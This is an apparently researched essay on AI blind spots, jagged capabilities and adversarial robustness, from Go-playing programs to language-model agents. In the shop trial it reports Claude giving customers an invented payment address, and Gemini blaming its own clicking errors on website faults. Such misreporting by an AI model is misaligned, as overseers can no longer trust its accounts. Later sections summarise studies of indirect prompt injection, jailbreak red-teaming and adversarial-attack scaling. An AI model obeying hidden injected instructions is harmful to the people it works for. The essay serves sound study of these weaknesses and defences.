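Training is more sensitive to the flaw than a count of wins is, because it also corrects the network's judgement of individual positions. But the network has limited capacity, and only one game in 1,000 trains it on the flaw. If repairing the flaw lowered the win rate in all other games by a tenth of a percentage point, the program's overall win rate would fall.

When a system faces more kinds of situation, testing can also leave more of its blind spots undiscovered. A system with 10,000 blind spots, each of which comes up once in a million cases, fails in about 1% of cases. A million random tests would reveal around 6,300 of the blind spots and miss 3,700. A system with ten million blind spots, each of which comes up once in a billion cases, also fails in about 1% of cases, but a million tests would reveal only about 10,000 of them and miss more than 9.9 million. The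 two systems perform equally well on average and in tests, but the second has far more undiscovered blind spots for an attacker to find.

These invented figures rest on the assumption that every blind spot is a separate flaw, and the best reply to the argument is that this assumption is false. Someone who understands why a ring of stones is in danger doesn't have to learn each size and position of ring separately. If a general system has the right concepts, it need not have a thousand times as many blind spots in a world with a thousand times as many situations.

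### Do capable learners find the right concepts?

Some AI researchers expect capable systems to learn the right concepts without special effort. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different minds studying the same world will arrive at roughly the same version of certain concepts, which might include "tree". A learner could in principle adopt a slightly different concept that covers nearly all the same objects, but it would tend to drift toward the ordinary one.

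*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* presents KataGo as evidence against this. Go has few concepts, and the author had been certain that strong programs would learn the basic ones properly. KataGo instead learned something that almost always matches the human concept of a safe group in normal play, and an attacker can win by exploiting the difference.

One commenter replied that the network could have learned either of two simple concepts, the true number of a group's liberties or a stone-by-stone count that goes wrong on large rings. The stone-by-stone count is easier to compute because it needs no record of which points it has already included. The two so rarely differ in ordinary games that a small difference in how easy they are to learn could decide which one the network acquires. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine that works on branching structures but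 goes around endlessly when the structure contains a loop.

Another reader thought the attack supported the hypothesis. The post's author suggested this might be because people can describe the attack in ordinary Go terms, as a race between groups to capture each other. The attacking program could instead have won through a string of slightly odd moves with no pattern anyone could name.

A third suggestion was that natural concepts exist but are hard to find, and that more capable systems will find them. Someone objected that if a concept is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it, it makes little sense to call it natural. This is a good objection to the strong form of the hypothesis, and KataGo is good evidence that great skill in a domain doesn't guarantee the right concepts. A weaker hypothesis could still be true, that learners converge on the right concept when their experience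 regularly distinguishes it from its near-copies.

A capable system could have more blind spots in the real world than in Go, or fewer. The real world has many more concepts, and for each one a system may learn a near-copy instead, an error that ordinary experience rarely exposes. But the same concept is used in many different tasks. A system that counted some things twice would make mistakes in bookkeeping, stocktaking and programming, so there would be many chances to correct the error during training.

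### Long tasks and recoverable errors

Blind spots also cause failures when there is no opponent, and a long task gives them more opportunities. If a system has a probability *p* of making a fatal error at each step, and the errors are independent, then

chance of finishing *n* steps without a fatal error = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate per step, *p*, is 0.1%, the system finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368). To finish 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

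Most errors in real work aren't fatal, though. A programmer breaks something, sees a test fail and fixes it. If a system repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, the fatal error rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*), which makes a large difference over 1,000 steps:

| Share of errors repaired in time | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

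Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. If one task in ten has a 1% error rate per step and the other nine have none, the average is still 0.1% per step, but at least 90% of tasks finish without an error. An opponent would choose the error-prone tasks.

General systems can recover in ways KataGo can't. They can reason about an unfamiliar situation, write a short program to count what they can't judge quickly, look something up or ask a person. KataGo's search relies on the network that misjudges rings of stones, whereas a separate counting program would not make the same mistake.

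A system can ask for help or repair an error only after it notices that something is wrong, and a blind spot can keep it from noticing in time. If KataGo had asked for help whenever its estimated winning chances fell below 90%, it would usually have asked only after its ring of stones was beyond saving. A system might repair 99% of its errors overall but almost none of those in its blind spots, so its overall recovery rate could be a very misleading guide to how it would perform under attack.

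### Unlimited tries against a frozen opponent

Few real opponents can practice without limit against a program that never changes, as the Go attacker could. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compared this to querying a simulator of Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness. A commenter on Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs* argued that a weak player who could reset a copy of Carlsen after every match would eventually find a way to beat it, but that the trick would work on the real Carlsen only once.

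The same reader thinks the real weakness of AI systems is that they have basically finished learning once people start using them. Wang and colleagues defend their frozen target similarly, noting that developers commonly release a trained model and leave its settings unchanged. Anyone who can run a copy can practise in private for as long as they like. An attacker may not even need a copy of the target, since Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records and used it on a program someone else had set up. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could develop an attack on an openly available system and then use it on a closed one.

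Regular updates could make an attack obsolete. The attack trained against KataGo's strongest 2022 network also worked well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack trained against that early network didn't carry over to the later ones either. However, each of these networks had weaknesses of its own.

If attackers have to practise on the live system, the number of tries they get matters a great deal. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, but only a 1% chance in ten. An operator can therefore get a lot of protection by limiting attempts, watching for suspicious failures and repairing every copy after the first loss. This makes the objection about frozen opponents strong for a system people can reach only through a closely monitored service, but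 weak for one anybody can download.

### People have blind spots too

Humans are general, can reason and ask for help, and learn from their losses, yet optical illusions and confidence tricks still work on them. There may be a general reason for this. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial inputs if it makes some mistakes on noisy or naturally varying inputs and those inputs have many dimensions, as pictures do.

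Researchers have also tested whether changes designed to fool machines affect people. Participants looked at two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they wanted, then chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In some of the experiments, the photograph showed something else, and the researchers had altered one version to make image classifiers label it a cat. Across three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people chose the version the classifiers rated as the better match about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The smallest alterations changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

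In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers tried an alteration of that size on a live audience. About 50% more people raised their hands for the version altered so that classifiers would label it a cat than for one altered so that they would label it a truck. A show of hands is weak evidence, since people can see how others vote, but the result fits the experiments. In both the talk and the experiments, people only leaned toward the classifiers' answer, whereas the classifiers changed their answer completely.

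In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced a much larger effect by altering pictures with adversarially trained networks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original category, though random noise of the same size leaves people's answers stable. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with ordinary networks barely affected people's answers. The researchers limited the total size of each change but not its visibility, so some participants may simply have reported animal features that the network had put in the picture.

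If adversarial training makes a network sensitive to the same changes as people, it has probably also moved the network's concepts closer to human ones. A commenter in the Go discussion had expected robustness training to have that effect.

Earlier evidence on whether people and machines respond alike to misleading images was mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could reliably predict how machines would label many kinds of misleading image, from television static to handwritten digits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement, which fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on features like colour. Veerabadran and colleagues largely avoided that problem by comparing two versions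 of the same photograph, which have the same obvious features.

Machines can find weaknesses in human decisions too. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes research by Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan that used neural-network models of human choice to train machines to steer people's decisions. Their three experiments covered choosing between actions, holding back a response and social decisions. An attacker can practise on such a model, as on the imaginary Carlsen simulator.

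People have many blind spots, which suggests that general competence doesn't remove them altogether. People still cope well in the open world, partly because they differ from one another, learn from being fooled and ask others for advice. They are also harder to exploit because nobody can copy a person, reset them and run a million trials. Attackers can do that to any AI system they can download, so a system with judgement exactly as robust as a person's could be much more exploitable.

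### Predictions that would separate the two views

People who expect the open world to produce more blind spots and people who expect general competence to remove them can both find support in results that are already known. It would be more informative if they committed to predictions about experiments like these before anyone ran them:

| Experiment | If wider domains produce more blind spots | If general competence removes them |
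|---|---|---|
| Widen a game in stages and increase training in proportion | Attacks get cheaper relative to training, and more varied | Attacks cost as much or more at each stage |
| Attack programs trained without ordinary self-play | Cheap attacks still work | Cheap attacks fail |
| Repair one weakness and look for variations | Each variation needs its own repair | One repair covers the whole family |
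| Let the defender learn from losses and limit the attacker's tries | The attacker soon finds new weaknesses | Attacks stop working after a few losses |
| Give a general system tools, time and a person to consult | It fails confidently without using them | It checks or asks before the damage is done |

Both sides would also have to agree in advance on the attacker's budget and on what counts as a failure, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. In the nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, three of the defended versions of KataGo seemed relatively robust against the attackers trained to beat them. The final attacker beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on bad strategies.

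## How uneven are today's general AI systems, and is the unevenness shrinking?

Today's general AI systems are still much more uneven than people, though developers close some of the gaps very quickly. On a set of simple puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions in September. Reliability has improved more slowly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 17 hours, but it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take about four minutes.

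### A single number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a jaggedness index that compares a system with people on a list of tasks. For each task *i*, they take the system's score *xᵢ*, subtract the human average *μᵢ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σᵢ*, a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

*zᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*

A result of +1 puts the system one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. In their example, results above 3 count as 3 and results below −3 count as −3, so that one enormous superhuman skill can't swamp everything else. The index *J* is the spread of these results across all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

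*J* = √( Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² / *N* )

A perfectly smooth system scores 0, however good or bad it is overall. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests: a mathematics competition marked out of 15 and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
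| Mathematics, in standard deviations | 0 | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles solved | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| Visual puzzles, in standard deviations | 0 | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two results. It fell because the newer model improved much more at the visual puzzles than at mathematics, where the older model was already strong.

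Two tasks can't establish a trend. If both models scored two standard deviations below the human average on a third task, the index would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model slightly more jagged. The tests also have different maximum scores, 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 in the visual test, so a flawless system would still have an index of 0.47. And the two human averages come from different groups, with expert competitors as the comparison group in mathematics.

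Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration and leave measuring real systems to later researchers, who will have to choose a list of tasks. They might take ten to twenty broad categories from a psychological theory of mental abilities, but averaging within such broad categories could hide an important weakness. They might instead use a European catalogue of occupational skills, which has about 14,000 entries. Neither list would reveal a blind spot within a single task, because the index uses only the average score for each task.

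### Why abilities develop unevenly

One likely cause is that developers can train a model much more intensively when a computer can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code in seconds. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner contrasts such tasks with business strategy, where the result may take years to appear, and with planning children's summer camps. Planning camps isn't intellectually demanding, but parents have to weigh dates, reviews and where their children's friends are going, and there is no simple formula for scoring the result.

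Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers may make models more jagged by pushing them toward specific goals, and that larger or more varied collections of training text may make them smoother. They hope developers will test these hypotheses.

Tasks also differ in how easily a model can get the information they require. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model's input, because code is already text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the finances of their policy research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward computer systems, know which written guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. Very little of that is written down in one place. Physical work leaves even less of a record. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds his own equipment, and she doubts that a system without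 years of such tinkering could advise him as well as an experienced colleague could over a video call.

Some odd failures occur because language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters. A model that receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens has no direct access to the letters, so counting the r's can be harder for it than explaining how the plant reproduces. This kind of gap is fairly easy to fix, since a model with a programming tool can count the letters with one line of code.

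Memory may be harder to improve. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the idea of a jagged frontier, points out that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do. He cites a group of scientists who found rapid progress in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory.

Mollick also thinks that the shape of the frontier depends on what AI companies choose to work on. He applies the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", which means a single problem that holds back a whole technology. Models improved rapidly at mathematics once it had become an obvious obstacle. AI-written slide presentations suddenly became much more useful when image generation improved, although models had been able to summarise the material for over a year. If he is right, jaggedness will change in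 sudden jumps rather than shrink steadily, as companies find the weakness that matters most to them and concentrate on it.

### The rise on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are useful for finding such sudden jumps because their designers choose problems that people find easy and machines find hard. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one small coloured grid into another. According to *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a forum post from July 2026, no model reached the 85% target until December 2024.

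ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and achieve it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on finishing the levels and on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

It also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model retains between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted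 the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as it does in its own products.

| Model | Test | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Official | Standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official | With OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, run by OpenAI | Standard | 13.3% |
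| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, run by OpenAI | With OpenAI's memory features | 38.3% |

The fair comparison over time is therefore between 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard harness as a way to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize staff believe a future human-level system should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI recommends tests that match how people use its models, which are more informative about what a deployed system can do. With the memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than it scored in the standard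 harness at maximum effort, so much of its apparent weakness at these games came from difficulty keeping track of its own work.

ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person. But on 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort, using the harness with memory features, needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. In a separate experiment that let it write and run code, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to plan routes, handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

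These results show that a large gap can close within months, but Astra may still have similar gaps elsewhere, and ARC Prize doesn't claim otherwise. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so an agent that guesses wrong about how something works can usually find out within a few moves.

### Reliability and long tasks

The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% and 99% horizons are defined in the same way. *Current Limitations of LLMs* puts Claude Mythos at around 17 hours for 50%, 3 hours for 80% and 4 minutes for 99%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 17-hour figure is only a rough guide.

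Part of this difference is just arithmetic. If a system were equally likely to fail in every minute of every task, and its 50% horizon were 17 hours, then

chance of finishing a task of *t* hours = 0.5^(*t*/17)

and its horizons would compare with the reported ones as follows:

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours | about 17 hours |
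| 80% | 5.5 hours | about 3 hours |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |

A perfectly even system would still have a much shorter horizon at 99% success than at 50%. But the reported 99% horizons are shorter still, as one would expect if tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty for the model, so that it failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones. The figures are rough, so the calculation is only suggestive, but it separates unevenness from the ordinary difficulty of working for a long time without a mistake.

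*Current Limitations of LLMs* is optimistic about the trend in reliability. On METR's charts, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time follows the length they complete 50% of the time after a fairly stable delay, and GPT-4 completed only 29% of four-minute tasks three years earlier. If that continues, models will eventually almost always complete the tasks they now complete half the time. There would still be a gap between what a system can sometimes do and what it can reliably do, but it would appear at longer and longer tasks.

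A failure rate also doesn't show whether a system keeps failing the same tasks. Two systems could each average 90% on a set of ten software tests, but one might have a blind spot and always fail the same test, while the other is unsteady and fails each test one time in ten.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its error into two parts:

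error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. With squared errors, it is 0 for the system that always fails the same test and 0.9 for the unsteady one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The tendency of harder questions to need more reasoning can't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

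Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. These models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the pattern may hold up better than the exact numbers.

Developers can use repetition to reduce errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that recur each time. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers to each question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias unchanged. *Current Limitations of LLMs* describes how a second pass could cut a 10% error rate to about 1% if it catches nine mistakes in ten. A second pass doesn't help with mistakes that it is also prone to make. Repetition is also often impossible outside a test, because a system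 that has sent an email or deleted a file can't start again from the same position.

### Distracting details and everyday mistakes

In Apple's experiment, irrelevant remarks, such as one about undersized kiwis, made models fail simple arithmetic problems. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it shows one way language models have failed but not how often the systems of late 2026 still fail that way. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is encouraging but not conclusive, because a system could learn new games quickly and still change its answer when someone rephrased a question.

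Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review why a high test score can hide this kind of problem. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems during training. Even without such leaks, a test that words each question only one way can't show whether the model depends on that wording, so researchers have to write variations to find out.

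Failures in practical work are less tidy than failures in tests. Toner describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for employees. Claude set prices and took requests, which was impressive, but it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave customers an invented payment address, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. In another project, Google's Gemini ran an online store and reported a series of technical faults in the website. It could write a readable account of its experience, but it couldn't recognise that nearly all of these faults were its own mistakes in clicking on the page.

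Small gaps can also keep people involved in work that a system otherwise does very well. One Useful Thing reports a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of an estimated 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Although those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, a person still had to deal with them.

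### Will the gaps fade?

Mitchell thinks that jaggedness reflects a difference in kind between language models and people. Someone who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but AI systems often aren't. She attributes this to how they learn. Language models begin by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, whereas people explore the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them. The models' strange errors suggest that any internal picture of the world they form isn't like ours. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

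Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against part of this argument. The games require active exploration, and Astra learned most of them with less exploration than people needed. A defender of Mitchell's position could reply that Astra may still understand the games differently from the way people do, and that the difference would show up on other tasks. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test unless its supporters predict which tasks the next models will fail.

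The writer Tomas Pueyo, by contrast, expects AI to improve so quickly that jaggedness stops mattering. A system might always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but if it runs the machine better than any person, few customers will care. The jaggedness index has a similar assumption built in, because a system more than three standard deviations above people at every task would count as perfectly smooth. In reply, One Useful Thing suggests that problems such as memory may be so hard to fix that AI never fully covers the range of human work, even while it is superhuman at other tasks.

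Others expect AI systems to fix their own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its weaknesses. Toner describes a related expectation that once AI can automate AI research, it will use that ability to get better at everything it is bad at. She doesn't rule this out, but she focuses on the transition, because the order in which abilities arrive could matter a great deal even if the gaps eventually close.

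A system can fix its own mistakes only if it detects them. Astra's maze program compared its predictions with the actual game, so a mistaken assumption about the guards would soon have shown up. Gemini also had feedback, because the buttons didn't respond, but it attributed this to a fault in the website.

In the comments under *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a reader and the post's author disagreed about whether models that improve on a famous benchmark also improve at other tasks. The reader compared benchmarks to tiny islands in an ocean of tasks that people can do. When a benchmark becomes famous, the reader argued, AI companies work on it and it becomes another isolated strength. The post's author thought that models learn whole categories of task, perhaps only a few dozen in all, and cited the spread of their abilities across poetry, computer use and mathematics as evidence.

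Closing a known gap is weak evidence about gaps that nobody has looked for. Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses, researchers publish tests for 50 of them, and developers fix all 50. The system still has 950 weaknesses if each repair affects only the problem it was aimed at, but none if each repair also removes 19 related ones. The published scores would be the same in both cases. In Go, KataGo learned to withstand attacks that its developers knew about but kept losing to new variations.

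ARC Prize guards against memorisation by keeping some of its games private, but those games have the same format as the public ones. OpenAI mentions one informal case in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. A single win at the sequel to a well-known game is weak evidence. A large set of tasks unlike any published test, chosen before anyone knew which ones the models would find hard, would be a much better test of whether the repairs carry over to other tasks.

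## Does greater capability make AI systems harder to exploit?

Greater capability sometimes makes an AI system harder to exploit, but not reliably. Larger models can resist attacks better or worse than smaller ones, and two models of almost equal ability can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. The biggest recent improvements seem to have come from developers who worked directly on security.

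### Comparing the slopes

Developers can often predict how a model's ordinary errors will fall as they spend more computing power on training. In many cases the error rate follows a power law:

error rate = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the computing power, and *a* and *b* are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with steepness *b*. In 2023, Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI proposed measuring the same slope for robustness and comparing the two. If successful attacks fall more slowly than ordinary errors, the gap between average-case and worst-case performance will widen as systems improve. If both fall at the same rate, they will stay in proportion. If attacks fall faster, scale should eventually close the gap.

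Suppose that ordinary errors fall as *C*^(−0.3) and successful attacks as *C*^(−0.1), and that a system starts with a 10% error rate and loses to half of all attacks:

| Computing power | Ordinary errors | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.3% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 0.16% | 12.6% |

A thousandfold increase in computing power cuts errors about eightfold but only halves the number of successful attacks. The developer would need a billion times the original computing power to cut successful attacks eightfold.

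An attack's success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries, so researchers also measure the resources the attack requires, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

### Image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with scale on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures, using adversarial training throughout. They then fitted a formula to the results:

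*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

*L* measures error on both ordinary and attacked pictures, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. *E* is the error that would remain however large they became. More realistic training pictures lower both *B* and *E*.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same computing power, a network less than a third of the size did about one percentage point better. The researchers' best network classified 93.7% of unaltered pictures and 73.7% of attacked ones correctly. The previous record on attacked pictures was about 71%.

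But the formula also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, roughly the researchers' estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. They estimated that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would take about 3,000 years to do them.

To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their average score was 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that in 727 cases the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else, so the original label was no longer a fair answer. Leaving out those pictures raised the network's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%. The test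 had therefore been partly unfair, but a gap of about 17 points remained. That gap probably overstates people's advantage somewhat, because the attacks were aimed at the network and not at people.

More recent work also finds that robustness improves slowly with model size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the rate at which altered pictures fooled a classifier fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the alterations, such as random noise and geometric masks, weren't tailored to the particular network, so the result is better evidence of how classifiers handle unusual pictures than of how they withstand a determined attacker. The trend also can't continue unchanged, because the fitted line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

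### Language models of different sizes

In language models, size alone has had less consistent effects. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie, Gleave and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the model and the computing power available to the attacker and the defender. They used two families of models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. The attacks searched for a short string of text that changed the model's answer when added to an example.

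Before any defensive training, the benefit of size depended on the task. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller. When the models compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

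Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Performance on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models learned to resist the attack from fewer examples, but they needed more computing power to reach the same robustness because they use more of it on each example.

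Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker would have to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time on the spam task as the defender trained for longer. Their results roughly fit this relationship:

attacker's computing power = *k* · (defender's computing power)^*s*

For every model size, *s* was less than 1, so the attacker could match an increase in the defender's spending with a proportionally smaller one. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

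The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters, but the trend is the best evidence in these studies that scale could favour the defender.

The defence was also less effective against unfamiliar attacks. The models had trained against strings at the end of the text. When the researchers moved the string to shortly before the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably. KataGo had similar trouble when attackers changed the position and shape of the ring, though greater size seemed to help the language models resist slightly different attacks.

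### Do the most capable current models resist better?

AI agents, which browse websites, read messages and use other software, face an attack called indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the agent will read while working for somebody else, and the agent follows them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a large public competition in which the proportion of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored better on difficult science questions were slightly harder to attack. The correlation was −0.31, so differences in science scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

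Newer tests show a similar pattern. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much performance ten models lost when researchers disturbed their interactions in controlled ways. The three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much on average as the others. But on one set of tasks, one DeepSeek model lost more than ten times as much as another whose capability score differed by only one point. The overall trend wasn't statistically significant, though with ten models, only a strong trend would be.

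*INFUSE* (2026), another test of indirect prompt injection, found no consistent advantage for newer or more capable models. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases, its successor GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the small GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%.

In some studies, more capable models were easier to exploit. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the models that produced better travel plans, articles and code were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three of Meta's Llama models and found that the one best at following instructions was the easiest to attack on every test. One plausible explanation is that a model can do what an attacker wants only if it can understand and carry out the attacker's instructions. Defensive training made all three Llama models more robust.

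Comparisons between finished products can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers put different amounts of work into defence. A company with a very capable model may also have a large security team, which would make capability look more protective than it is. Another may neglect security while it concentrates on performance, which would have the opposite effect. Howe and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving models of different sizes the same training, but their models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

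### More time to reason

Developers can also use more computing power when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this defence on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker could write anything. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions.

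On most tasks with an unambiguous right answer, attacks succeeded less often the longer the model reasoned, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models to resist these particular attacks. Longer reasoning required more computing power and time, but it also improved ordinary performance.

OpenAI also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules. The testers didn't know how much reasoning the model was doing. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other reasoning levels.

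| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
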